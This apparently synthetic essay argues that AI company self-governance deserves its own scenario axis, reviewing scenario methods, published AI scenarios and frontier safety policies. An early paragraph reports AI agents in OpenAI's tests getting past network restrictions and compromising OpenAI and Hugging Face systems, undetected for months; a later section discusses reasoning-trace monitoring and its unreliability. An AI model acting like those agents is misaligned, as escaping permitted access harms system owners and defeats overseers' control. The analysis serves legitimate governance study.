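# Industry self-governance as a separate dimension in AI governance scenarios

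## What a scenario axis is and who can govern AI

Scenario planning means preparing for a future nobody can forecast by writing several accounts of how it might go. Companies, governments and research groups use it for artificial intelligence, and their scenarios often include a scale for AI governance, from weak to strong. That scale often counts only what governments do, but AI companies also set rules for themselves, and their insurers, investors and customers set conditions too. Whether to give these private rules and conditions a separate scale is a choice of method that affects which futures planners consider.

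Two futures set in the early 2030s could have equally weak AI law, with few rules that anyone can enforce. In the careful future, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test each model for dangerous abilities, open it to outside auditors, and hold it back if it fails. In the careless future, the same companies release models when a rival does and keep their test results private. A scale that measures only AI law would put both futures at the same point. A scale that combines law and company conduct would separate them, but it would put the careful future beside one with moderate laws and companies that do little to govern themselves. Someone drafting an emergency law, or deciding how far a hospital should rely on these models, would plan differently for each of these futures.

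### Axes, uncertainties and the two-by-two grid

Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, found more than two dozen definitions of "scenario" and settled on defining it as a description of a possible future state, the story of how that state might come about, or both. They also catalogued 23 variations of technique and regretted that most practitioners knew only one, the two-by-two grid from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* traces the grid to 1968, when Pierre Wack, director of economics at Shell's French company, drew a chart with the availability of natural gas on one side and, on the other, whether France would liberalise its oil regime. No notes survive on why Wack chose those two factors.

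Later planners turned the choice into a procedure. In *The Futures Toolkit*, the British government's guide to such methods, a group lists the forces that could change its field and places each on a chart of importance against certainty. Important forces with highly uncertain outcomes are called critical uncertainties. The group restates each one as a scenario axis, a scale between two opposite and plausible extremes, then crosses two axes and describes the world in each of the four quadrants. In *Scenarios* (2024), a worksheet that accompanies the toolkit, one axis runs from a short pandemic to a long one and the other from cross-border collaboration to national insularity, so one quadrant describes a long pandemic in a world of insular countries.

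Van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006), in *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique*, followed professional futurists at a Dutch planning institute for two years and found three coexisting understandings of the axes: as a "backbone", a "building scaffold" and a "foundation". People can agree on a pair of axes and still disagree about how much depends on them. Two axes give four scenarios and three give eight, which is more than most readers will keep apart, so a new axis usually has to replace an existing one or be justified in some other way.

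To serve as a scenario axis, a factor must first be uncertain in a particular way. In *Borrowing from Keynes’ A Treatise on Probability*, Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde describe a hypothetical mining company that supplies metals for electric-car batteries and wants to estimate its own value in five years. Sales of electric cars could plausibly be as low as 20 million or as high as 100 million. The planners already know that sales matter, and the two figures are only rough stand-ins for "low" and "high". They are mainly unsure which extreme the outcome will be nearer to. Derbyshire and colleagues would rank factors by how little evidence bears on that question, without using probabilities. Equal probabilities can hide a difference in evidence. For example, someone might give even odds on a match between two well-matched tennis players they have studied, and the same odds on two complete strangers,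 despite knowing nothing about the strangers. By this test, private rules for AI look like a fair candidate, because the record of safety promises by frontier developers is a few years long and comes from a small number of firms.

The importance of self-governance is easier to show. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. How long the agents could continue depended on the quality of a company's own monitoring.

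An axis must not restate another axis, and this condition is hard to meet. UNDP, the United Nations Development Programme, tells teams to choose two drivers that do not overlap in scope or effects. But it also notes in the same guide that drivers with many connections to other drivers are often the most important ones. These two pieces of advice conflict, and in practice planners accept some overlap. The pandemic worksheet defines a short pandemic partly by decisive responses and fast vaccine development, which cross-border collaboration would help to bring about. Its two axes still work because a collaborating world can suffer a long pandemic. One axis can have some influence on the other, but a pair fails if planners can infer the position on one axis from the position on the other.

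Planners who worry too much about overlap can merge things that should stay separate. The worked example in *The Futures Toolkit* is a British government project on how society might change by 2050 as the country cuts its emissions. The horizontal axis ran from low to high "social cohesion and institutional trust" and combined narrower scales. One ran from businesses that act against targets and regulation to businesses that agree strict emissions targets and act on them. Another ran from declining to resurgent trust in government. Merging them produced a readable grid but left no quadrant for a society that has lost faith in its government while its companies cut emissions. Such a society closely resembles the careful AI future.

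### Who makes the rule, who checks it, and what follows a breach

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, defines governance in a way that covers companies as well as states. In *On Private Governance*, an essay in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, governing means setting rules for how people should use systems and resources, enforcing those rules, settling disputes about them and holding rule-breakers to account. Private governance is "all the governing activity that happens outside of formal governments". Ball adds that this does not mean governance by the AI industry, since a private body can involve many other parts of society.

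State governance consists of the rules on AI that a government makes and can enforce by law, licence, procurement or order. Industry self-governance consists of the rules that AI developers set for themselves and enforce, individually or jointly. Private governance consists of industry self-governance and the conditions that insurers, investors, customers and other non-state bodies impose.

Food hygiene law is a familiar example of state governance. Legislators make the rules and local council officers check that businesses follow them. According to Folkestone & Hythe District Council's *Food hygiene inspections*, an officer may enter at any reasonable time, usually arrives without notice, and may visit some premises every six months or more often. The Food Standards Agency says a breach can lead to a letter, a formal legal notice, seizure of suspect food and, in serious cases, closure or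 prosecution.

A trade association does the same work with weaker powers. ABTA, which represents British travel companies, holds its members to its *Code of Conduct*, under which it investigates both on its own initiative and in response to complaints. A committee of members, who run other travel firms, hears alleged breaches and can reprimand, fine, suspend or expel a firm, but ABTA cannot prosecute anyone. ABTA's *Code and ADR Report 2024-2025* records eight fixed penalties of £400 each.

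An insurer's fire rules are private governance but not self-governance. Suppose an insurer covers a furniture warehouse on condition that the owner fits sprinklers and keeps the exits clear. The insurer wrote the condition and may send a surveyor to check it. If the owner ignores it, the insurer can raise the premium, decline to renew, or contest a claim after a fire. The owner can look for a less strict insurer, whereas a restaurant cannot choose a different council.

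The difference between self-governance and the wider category affects which AI governance mechanisms can work. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems while they are running, defines a self-regulation scenario in which the participating companies set the standards and enforcement relies on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. Three of the study's governance mechanisms cannot work in this scenario because each depends on an attestation that means little unless a trusted third party backs it. An independent certifier may remove this obstacle, but the arrangement would then no longer be pure self-regulation.

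Real schemes also mix state and private parts. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes private bodies that certify developers who opt in. A government would authorise and oversee those bodies, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a mandate that would make the insurer the central body for the industry's self-regulation. Such schemes are best split, with the standards that a certifier or insurer writes placed on the private scale and the statute that authorises the certifier or compels the insurance placed on the state scale.

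### Four questions that measure strength

The two scales can be compared only if "strong" means the same thing on both. Four questions define strength on either scale: what a rule requires developers to do, which developers it covers, who verifies that they comply, and what happens to developers that breach it.

The questions stay close to existing accounts of regulation. CeSIA's *National Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes a regulatory regime made up of safety standards, visibility for the regulator, and enforcement. The questions add coverage to this list because companies compete. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others, so a demanding rule that binds half the frontier companies may do little about the other half.

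*Exploring the Use of Scenarios* warns that yes-or-no labels for the two ends of an axis tend to produce a good scenario, a bad one and the status quo. It recommends using several concrete descriptions at each end instead. For either kind of governance, these descriptions might read as follows.

| Question | Weak end | Strong end |
|---|---|---|
| What must a developer do? | Declare good intentions | Run specified tests and withhold a model that fails |
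| Whom does the rule cover? | Volunteers, for as long as they like | Every frontier developer, newcomers included |
| Who verifies? | The developer | An outsider with full access whom the developer cannot dismiss |
| What does a breach cost? | Some embarrassment | Serious money, or the right to release the model |

As written, the European Union's AI Act is towards the strong end. According to CeSIA, developers of the largest models must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which costs tens of millions of euros. A public body, the AI Office, can demand information and run its own evaluations. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

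In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. The commitment is specific and could allow better verification than many regulators manage, but it covers only two companies. As for the consequences of a breach, Rosenbacke and colleagues judge that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

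A strong answer to one question does not make up for a weak answer to another. A heavy fine deters nobody if no one looks for breaches, and perfect access achieves little if the evaluator's objection changes nothing. Powers can also look stronger on paper than they are. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a power to stop a model as only a claim until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation, and the same caution applies to a statutory fine that no regulator has levied.

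### Two views of the second axis

Treating state governance and private governance as separate axes, each either strong or weak, gives four possible worlds. The two worlds where both are strong or both are weak are uncontroversial, because a single scale already covers them. The dispute is over whether the mixed worlds, where one is strong and the other weak, are plausible enough for planners to consider.

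People who want a separate axis argue that private governance has its own causes. In the Hyperdimensional essay, Ball argues that states are right to change their rules slowly because they can imprison people. Private bodies lack that power and so can experiment, so the same surprise in AI could leave the law unchanged while private rules change within months. Companies have already acted without much compulsion. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 that published or updated a frontier safety policy in 2025, when most such risk management was voluntary. These policies set out how a developer will manage the risks of more capable models, though a published policy may still score badly on verification and on the consequences of a breach. More generally, Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, argue that researchers have overlooked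 substitutes for state pressure in countries where the state barely functions. If they are right, private rules can be strong where law is weak, and a planner who uses one scale for both will never examine that future.

The opposing view is that private governance follows state pressure, so a second axis would mostly repeat the first. Caution takes time and money that a rival can decline to spend, and CeSIA doubts that companies under competitive pressure have enough reason to account for the harm they might do to others. On this view, companies keep their promises because of what political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy, a credible threat that the state will legislate if an industry does not regulate itself. If the threat disappears, the careful future turns into the careless one, and if it remains, the promises eventually become law, so neither mixed world lasts long. Some history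 supports this view. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised banks and only later became binding by statute. Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary AI practices into legal requirements. In both cases the private rule came before the law, which fits the claim that the two scales end up together but is weaker evidence that the state was leading.

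## How published AI scenarios treat company self-governance

AI scenario writers must decide how to represent the conduct of AI companies. The British government's scenarios divide it among axes that measure other things, and a Brussels think tank includes it in the plots of its scenarios. One academic study makes self-regulation a separate scenario, while two political scientists place companies and states on a single axis. These choices affect which combinations of conditions a planner can describe.

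### Company conduct inside other axes

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as preparation for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes; who owns it, who can use it and what limits its supply; how safe it is; how widely people use it; and the geopolitical context.

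An updated set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), describes how the team turned these uncertainties into stories. Each uncertainty had two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. This method can handle more axes than a two-by-two grid because readers see only the selected scenarios. But a mixed world can be excluded at either stage, if the team finds it implausible or the voters find other scenarios more interesting.

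The June 2026 set has six critical uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Each of its five scenarios has a score from 1 to 5 on each of these axes. In 2023 the office counted job losses as part of how widely people use AI. After peer review, it made labour displacement a separate, sixth axis to avoid "conflating how widely AI is used with how it affects jobs".

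After the split, the scenarios called Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4 for adoption. Labour displacement scores 2 in Augmented Growth, where most people work alongside AI and unemployment stays stable, and 5 in Take-Off, where AI replaces workers on a large scale. A single scale could not have shown that AI use is equal in both scenarios while its effects on workers differ. The office separated the two factors even though they influence each other, since AI displaces few workers if few firms use it. This is a useful precedent for separating company self-governance from law.

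Both sets of scenarios leave out new British government policies because they are meant to test such policies. If a scenario already contained a law similar to a proposed one, a civil servant could not easily see what the proposal would change. The Government Office for Science admits that it is implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Other states do act in the scenarios. In the 2026 set, the US government steers its leading AI companies in some futures, and allied countries agree on safety standards in another.

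The scenarios leave out British policy because ministers will choose it later. That reason does not apply to companies, since ministers do not decide whether an American developer delays a dangerous model. By the office's own logic, company conduct should vary from one scenario to the next.

In practice, two of the other axes, distribution and security, cover company conduct. Distribution covers who controls the leading models and whether developers release the weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. Security covers whether AI systems act as intended and how much harm people do with them, so it reflects the quality of developers' safeguards. However, a security score describes a result without identifying who brought it about.

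The Transformation Economy scenario scores 4 for security and only 1 for global cooperation. Two American companies dominate the market, and their safeguards are hard to bypass. The US government also has a range of policy tools for influencing them. A planner cannot tell whether the relative safety of this world depends on the companies' own choices or on government pressure, and so cannot tell whether it would last under a new president or chief executive.

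The Government Office for Science considers strong industry standards only as a shock, an unlikely event that planners can use to test their plans. Its example is a world in which industry safety standards win universal support. The office is reasonable to consider universal support unlikely, but an axis for the strength of industry standards would also cover the more likely case in which several leading developers follow strict standards and others ignore them.

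The Department of Health and Social Care, which used the scenarios, reinterpreted the security axis as the question of whether governance frameworks can manage risk without making the country less competitive. That question does not separate the rules governments make from those suppliers make for themselves.

### What concentration reveals about restraint

*The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios vary in two ways, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of AI development. AI may automate AI research and bring rapid progress, or progress may level off. A single dominant actor may lead the development of advanced AI, or several competing actors may share it.

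Concentration affects how easily companies can restrain themselves. A developer far ahead of its rivals can delay a release without falling behind, and three companies can reach an agreement more easily than thirty. The Centre for Future Generations notes in its account of its methods that a large lead could give the leading developer more time to work on safety. But the developer may use that time for something else.

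In the centre's own scenarios, some companies restrain themselves and others do not, at different levels of market concentration. In one ending of Plateau, a future with many developers, a fictional company called OmniAI shows restraint after building a model that is good at finding security flaws. OmniAI normally gives its models away, but this time it withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent and adds protections against tampering. Within months, a research collective breaks the protections, and criminals use altered copies for a wave of hacking.

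In one ending of Big AI, a more concentrated future, rumours spread that five American companies have divided the world market between them. They coordinate well, but they do it to keep out competitors. In Diplomacy, companies hold back their most advanced systems as governments start to cooperate. This is only partly restraint, because the companies also use models without safety restrictions internally to speed up their own research. A planner judging how well any of these companies govern themselves would need to know what rules they follow and who checks that they follow them, and neither can be determined from the number of competitors.

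Read alone, the five British scenarios from 2023 could also mislead a reader into thinking that AI is safe when a few companies control it. The three with the lowest score for access had safety scores of 4 or 5, while the two with the highest score for access had safety scores of 1 and 2. Take-Off, in the 2026 set, does not fit this pattern. It scores 2 for access because a partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the most advanced American systems, and 1 for security because the people in charge dismiss safety concerns during an arms race with China.

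The Centre for Future Generations came close to including self-governance among its main parameters. It started with 25 and kept nine, chosen for their relevance to decisions and their causal independence from one another. One of the dropped parameters describes a leading company that crosses a danger threshold in its own frontier safety policy without the required safeguards. In theory, the company would have to pause. The centre saw "large uncertainty" about whether it would find a way to continue, but classed the event as an upstream driver, meaning that its effects would mostly show up in the competition between developers and the chance of an AI treaty.

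That classification helps avoid double counting, but it misses a more direct effect. A company that pauses may prevent a dangerous model from being built, whatever happens to its rivals or to a treaty. The final nine parameters include a binding safety agreement between at least 20 countries or regions, but no equivalent agreement between companies. The closest parameter, like the British security score, describes a result, namely whether safeguards in the leading closed models and in biological design tools are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse.

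The centre also had a practical reason to keep the list short. Nine true-or-false parameters give 512 combinations, which it had to reduce to about ten stories. A tenth parameter would have doubled the number of combinations.

The choice of experts may also have mattered. The centre excluded people with direct industry affiliations from its review group to keep it independent of commercial interests, although one reviewer had worked at OpenAI. The exclusion removed an obvious source of bias, but also many of the people who know how seriously companies take their own rules. The British office, by contrast, took advice from people at Google DeepMind and IBM.

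### Self-regulation as a separate scenario

In *Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, treats self-regulation as a scenario of its own. The paper covers twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while people use them. Some monitor use, for example by recording how much each customer uses a model. Others verify claims, such as which model produced an answer. The rest enforce rules, for example by filtering a model's output or switching the model off.

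Ansari rates each mechanism in four scenarios that differ in who has authority. A "lever" is central to what the people in charge can do, and a "supporting" mechanism adds some protection. An "irrelevant" mechanism serves no useful regulatory purpose. A "blocked" mechanism cannot operate because the scenario lacks something it needs. When two neighbouring ratings seemed possible, Ansari chose the more cautious one.

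| Who has authority | Levers | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A national government | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Several governments acting together | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| AI companies regulating themselves | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud platforms and AI marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Self-regulation has by far the fewest supporting mechanisms, with twelve. These are things large companies already do, such as checking who their customers are and limiting how many queries each customer can send. A joint promise could turn these practices into a common minimum standard, but it would bind only the companies that signed it.

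The single lever is access to a model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before it answers, which people can check for signs that the model is doing something it should not. Companies can offer this access without a law requiring it, and they currently do so in different ways. Anthropic has three display modes, OpenAI provides only summaries, and Google uses cryptographic signatures to protect the continuity of the trace. Ansari argues that legislators would struggle to write one rule for such different systems, whereas companies could agree on a common practice. But self-regulation's best tool is not very reliable, because a written trace may not match the computation that produced the answer.

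The three blocked mechanisms are ways of proving what a model did. One uses a sealed area of a computer chip to confirm which software handled a query. Another proves mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without exposing the model. The last attaches a hardware-backed certificate to each output. All three need an independent certifier, which Ansari's definition of self-regulation rules out.

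For now, allowing certifiers would make less difference than the table suggests. Ansari also rates the mathematical proofs and the output certificates as irrelevant for national governments and for platforms, because no company has turned them into a working product. Only the sealed-chip method has a supporting role in those two scenarios, so an independent certifier would probably help with just one of the three mechanisms. A reader who rejects the "blocked" category can count all three as irrelevant, which still leaves self-regulation with one lever.

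The platforms row matters more to the case for a second axis. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google host models from other developers and can set conditions on every query that passes through their systems, which is a form of private governance. Google, for example, checks for child sexual abuse material in images that its cloud customers send to Anthropic's models, in addition to Anthropic's own checks.

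Private governance therefore includes both the scenario with the fewest levers and the one with the most, and an average of the two would describe neither. A private axis would need to specify which companies it covers and what power they have over others. Platforms also have no control over anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, which is an important gap. Some of their power may belong to the state, since governments can use platforms to reach AI companies indirectly.

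The numbers in the table are one researcher's judgements. A second person checked how ready seven of the twenty mechanisms were for use, but nobody else rated the mechanisms against the four scenarios. The count of levers also treats them all as equally valuable and includes any that the people in charge could use, even if they never do. Ansari concludes that a complete system would combine several scenarios but rates each one separately, so the table cannot show whether companies' promises work better under a strict law or a weak one, which a planner needs to know about a mixed world.

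### Companies and states on one line

In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Daniel Schiff (2026), a political scientist at Purdue University, sets out five dimensions along which governance could vary. One is who leads, ranging from private leadership, where industry dominates, to shared control, where governments, academics, civil society and the people AI affects also have a say. The others are how centralised governance is, how strict its monitoring and enforcement are, how easily its rules change, and how many kinds of social harm it covers. Schiff discusses the choice between self-regulation and formal regulation as part of the monitoring and enforcement dimension, because that choice often determines how strict they will be.

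Schiff warns that the dimensions are not independent and that some combinations are more feasible than others. The combinations vary across other fields. Governments lead aviation safety, and enforcement is robust, though its quality varies by country. Private companies dominate organic food labelling, where producers can choose a favourable auditor and enforcement is inconsistent. These two cases suggest that private leadership leads to weak enforcement, but enforcement is also minimal in climate policy, where many groups share control.

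The remaining example, open-source software, relies on community norms and has no formal enforcement. None of the four fields combines private leadership with strict enforcement, the combination the careful future requires. Four examples are too few to rule it out, but they give a planner no model to copy. Schiff expects private companies to keep their dominant role in AI and compares the growing business of AI auditing to organic food labelling.

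Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, focuses more on power than on rules. In 2021 he described a "technopolar" world, in which large technology companies rival states, and sketched three futures for it. In two, companies overtake governments as leaders of a new order. In the third, states regain control of a fragmented internet during a technological cold war.

In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), Bremmer found that none of the three scenarios had fully come true. In the United States, a few technology companies had extraordinary power, sometimes with the government's support, while in China the state controlled its technology companies tightly. Some American technology leaders who had once wanted to escape the state were now trying to run it. Bremmer concluded that the main danger was a fusion of state and company power.

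A line with companies at one end and states at the other cannot represent such a fusion, because moving toward one side means moving away from the other. For the same reason, it cannot show a world where both govern AI strictly or where neither does.

It also treats power as if it were governance, but a company can be powerful enough to affect a war and still have very weak rules for how it uses that power. Bremmer describes how SpaceX kept Ukraine online in 2022 with its Starlink satellites. Months later its chief executive, Elon Musk, refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack because he feared escalation. He alone made that decision, which some people would call restraint, without public accountability, and even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

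The same problem appears at the state end of the line. In Take-Off, the government is deeply involved in AI development, yet security gets the lowest possible score. Planners who recorded only who was in control might mistake this world for one with strong AI regulation.

Schiff's dimensions partly solve the problem. Crossing leadership with enforcement would separate a careful industry from a careless one, and a strict government from a reckless one. But the enforcement dimension combines enforcement from every source, so strict companies under a weak law would get the same high score as careless companies under a strict law. The leadership dimension would separate these two cases only if the stricter side was also in charge.

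## How developers bind themselves with frontier safety policies

An AI company's frontier safety policy is usually the fullest written record of how it governs itself. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, but that count is a poor guide to strictness because a company can rewrite its policy. Anthropic issued four new versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its own.

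### From a threshold to a release

A frontier safety policy has seven parts: a capability threshold, a test, a required safeguard, a decision-maker, a rule on publication, some outside review, and a procedure for amendment. OpenAI's handling of biological risk in GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, shows how they work together.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds, High and the more serious Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available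 in 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

OpenAI cannot ask novices to build weapons, so it tests its models on related skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes four tests for the High threshold, which mostly involve troubleshooting laboratory procedures. OpenAI based the pass mark for each test on the performance of human experts. Astra scored 56 per cent on 322 virology questions, where the pass mark was 31, and 41 per cent on another test, where it was 54. On a third test, it answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, below the pass mark of 80, but it had refused to answer many of them, and counting refusals as correct raised its score to 90. On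 that basis Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Astra reached none of the pass marks on the four tests for the Critical threshold. OpenAI had set those marks itself, three of them after surveying 14 outside experts, and it called the choice difficult.

A High rating in biology requires OpenAI to protect the model against theft and misuse before release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests. It also runs a classifier that picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a second model, which blocks high-risk replies. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for responding safely to the most serious biological requests, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refused harmless requests slightly more often.

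The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, then considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. For Astra, leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI published the results with some details omitted. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had tested the model before release and recorded the highest scores it had yet seen on a virology test. OpenAI seeks such testing when it thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available, but the framework gives the tester no vote on the decision.

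A developer can amend its policy to change which risks the other parts apply to. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy and stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. According to Fortune (2025), the company said it would address political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring use. A model that was very good at manipulating voters would no longer cross a threshold, however well the rest of the process worked.

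### Three policies compared

Anthropic's policy has the same parts but assigns them differently. The table compares version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with OpenAI's framework.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the most dangerous capabilities | A list of company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
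| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
| What the company publishes | A risk report every three to six months | Test results and reasoning for each major release |
| When outside review happens | Always, if a report on a highly capable model has significant redactions | When OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible |
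| Who changes the policy | The board, after consulting a separate trust | OpenAI, with the Safety Advisory Group able to recommend updates |

Anthropic and OpenAI also set different thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's applies when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies when a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months. A superhuman AI research scientist would also meet it. Anthropic's threshold is therefore roughly double its baseline pace and OpenAI's five times, though the baselines differ. OpenAI also has a lower threshold for research, called High, which Astra did not reach.

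Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and uses early-warning tests to flag a model that is approaching one. For misuse risks, the developers then write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a governance body inside the company must approve it before general release. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. The two companies could move in opposite directions on much the same risk because each chooses which risks to track.

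Anthropic and OpenAI both keep these voluntary policies separate from their legal compliance documents. Anthropic's compliance documents address statutory definitions of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers duties such as those under the EU's AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go further than the law. This separation makes it easier to score self-governance and legal regulation separately, although a company can still write a voluntary rule with a future law in mind.

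### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Early versions defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter controls for more capable models. The company also committed to pausing training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

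After a year, Anthropic checked how well it had followed the policy and reported several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area could not establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed to track compliance better and that the policy should be more flexible.

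Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold. Version 2.2, in May 2025, narrowed one security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Both versions retained the central commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

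Anthropic gave up that commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Under the old policy, crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic was therefore close to facing a requirement that it might have found hard to meet.

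Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding standard, which calls for a strong argument that a model will not contribute to a catastrophe, is now one of the industry recommendations. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In exchange, the company took on new disclosure duties. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals but that they are not hard commitments. Its risk reports must cover every public model and any internal model that does large-scale research on its own, and must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the company defends a decision mainly by pointing out that rivals' models are already dangerous,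 the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must all approve the report.

The new external review is more independent than most outside testing of AI models. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost everything, and can publish their disagreements as long as they leave out confidential details. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers and sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the decision. Review is compulsory only when a report covers a model powerful enough to meet the AI research threshold and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need.

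Anthropic explained the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be more dangerous than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Axios reported that the company called for a global pause in AI development in June 2026, which fits the argument, since a pause by everyone would leave no careless company ahead.

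The argument for continuing depends on how rivals would respond to a pause, which nobody has tested. Anthropic hopes to influence the industry partly by setting an example, and stopping work on a valuable model would set about as strong an example as a company could. If every developer believes it is more careful than the others, each can also use this argument to conclude that it should be the one to continue.

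The charge that Anthropic broke a promise is partly right. By its own account, the earlier policy committed it to keeping risk at acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. Such a commitment is hardest to keep under competition, so withdrawing it because of competition removed much of its value. In Anthropic's defence, it had always described the policy as a living document, and it announced the change openly instead of quietly ignoring a rule still in force. That would be little comfort to anyone who had relied on the commitment to pause. For planners, the episode makes a commitment to stop weaker evidence of what a company will do in 2030 than its wording suggests, even when the company is sincere.

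Anthropic made three further revisions by the end of May 2026. Version 3.1 clarified the AI research threshold and made explicit that the company remained free, but not required, to pause. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The trust's new powers strengthen verification the most, because they let someone other than Anthropic's executives start a review.

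### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument. It must then match their overall level of protection, and delay until it does. Neither duty applies in a close race if at least one competitor at the frontier cannot make that argument.

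OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if a rival releases or develops a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune noted that this could extend to releasing a model with "critical risk", whereas OpenAI had earlier said it would release nothing above "medium risk". Google DeepMind warned more generally, in the February 2025 version of its framework, that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

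Suppose three developers protect their models at levels of 9, 9 and 3 on a ten-point scale. Under a clause like OpenAI's, either of the stricter companies could lower its protections towards 3 but would have to stay above that level, and might have to stop much higher to avoid adding to the overall risk. The least careful company therefore limits how far the others may go. If it improved from 3 to 8, the others would have almost no room to lower their protections.

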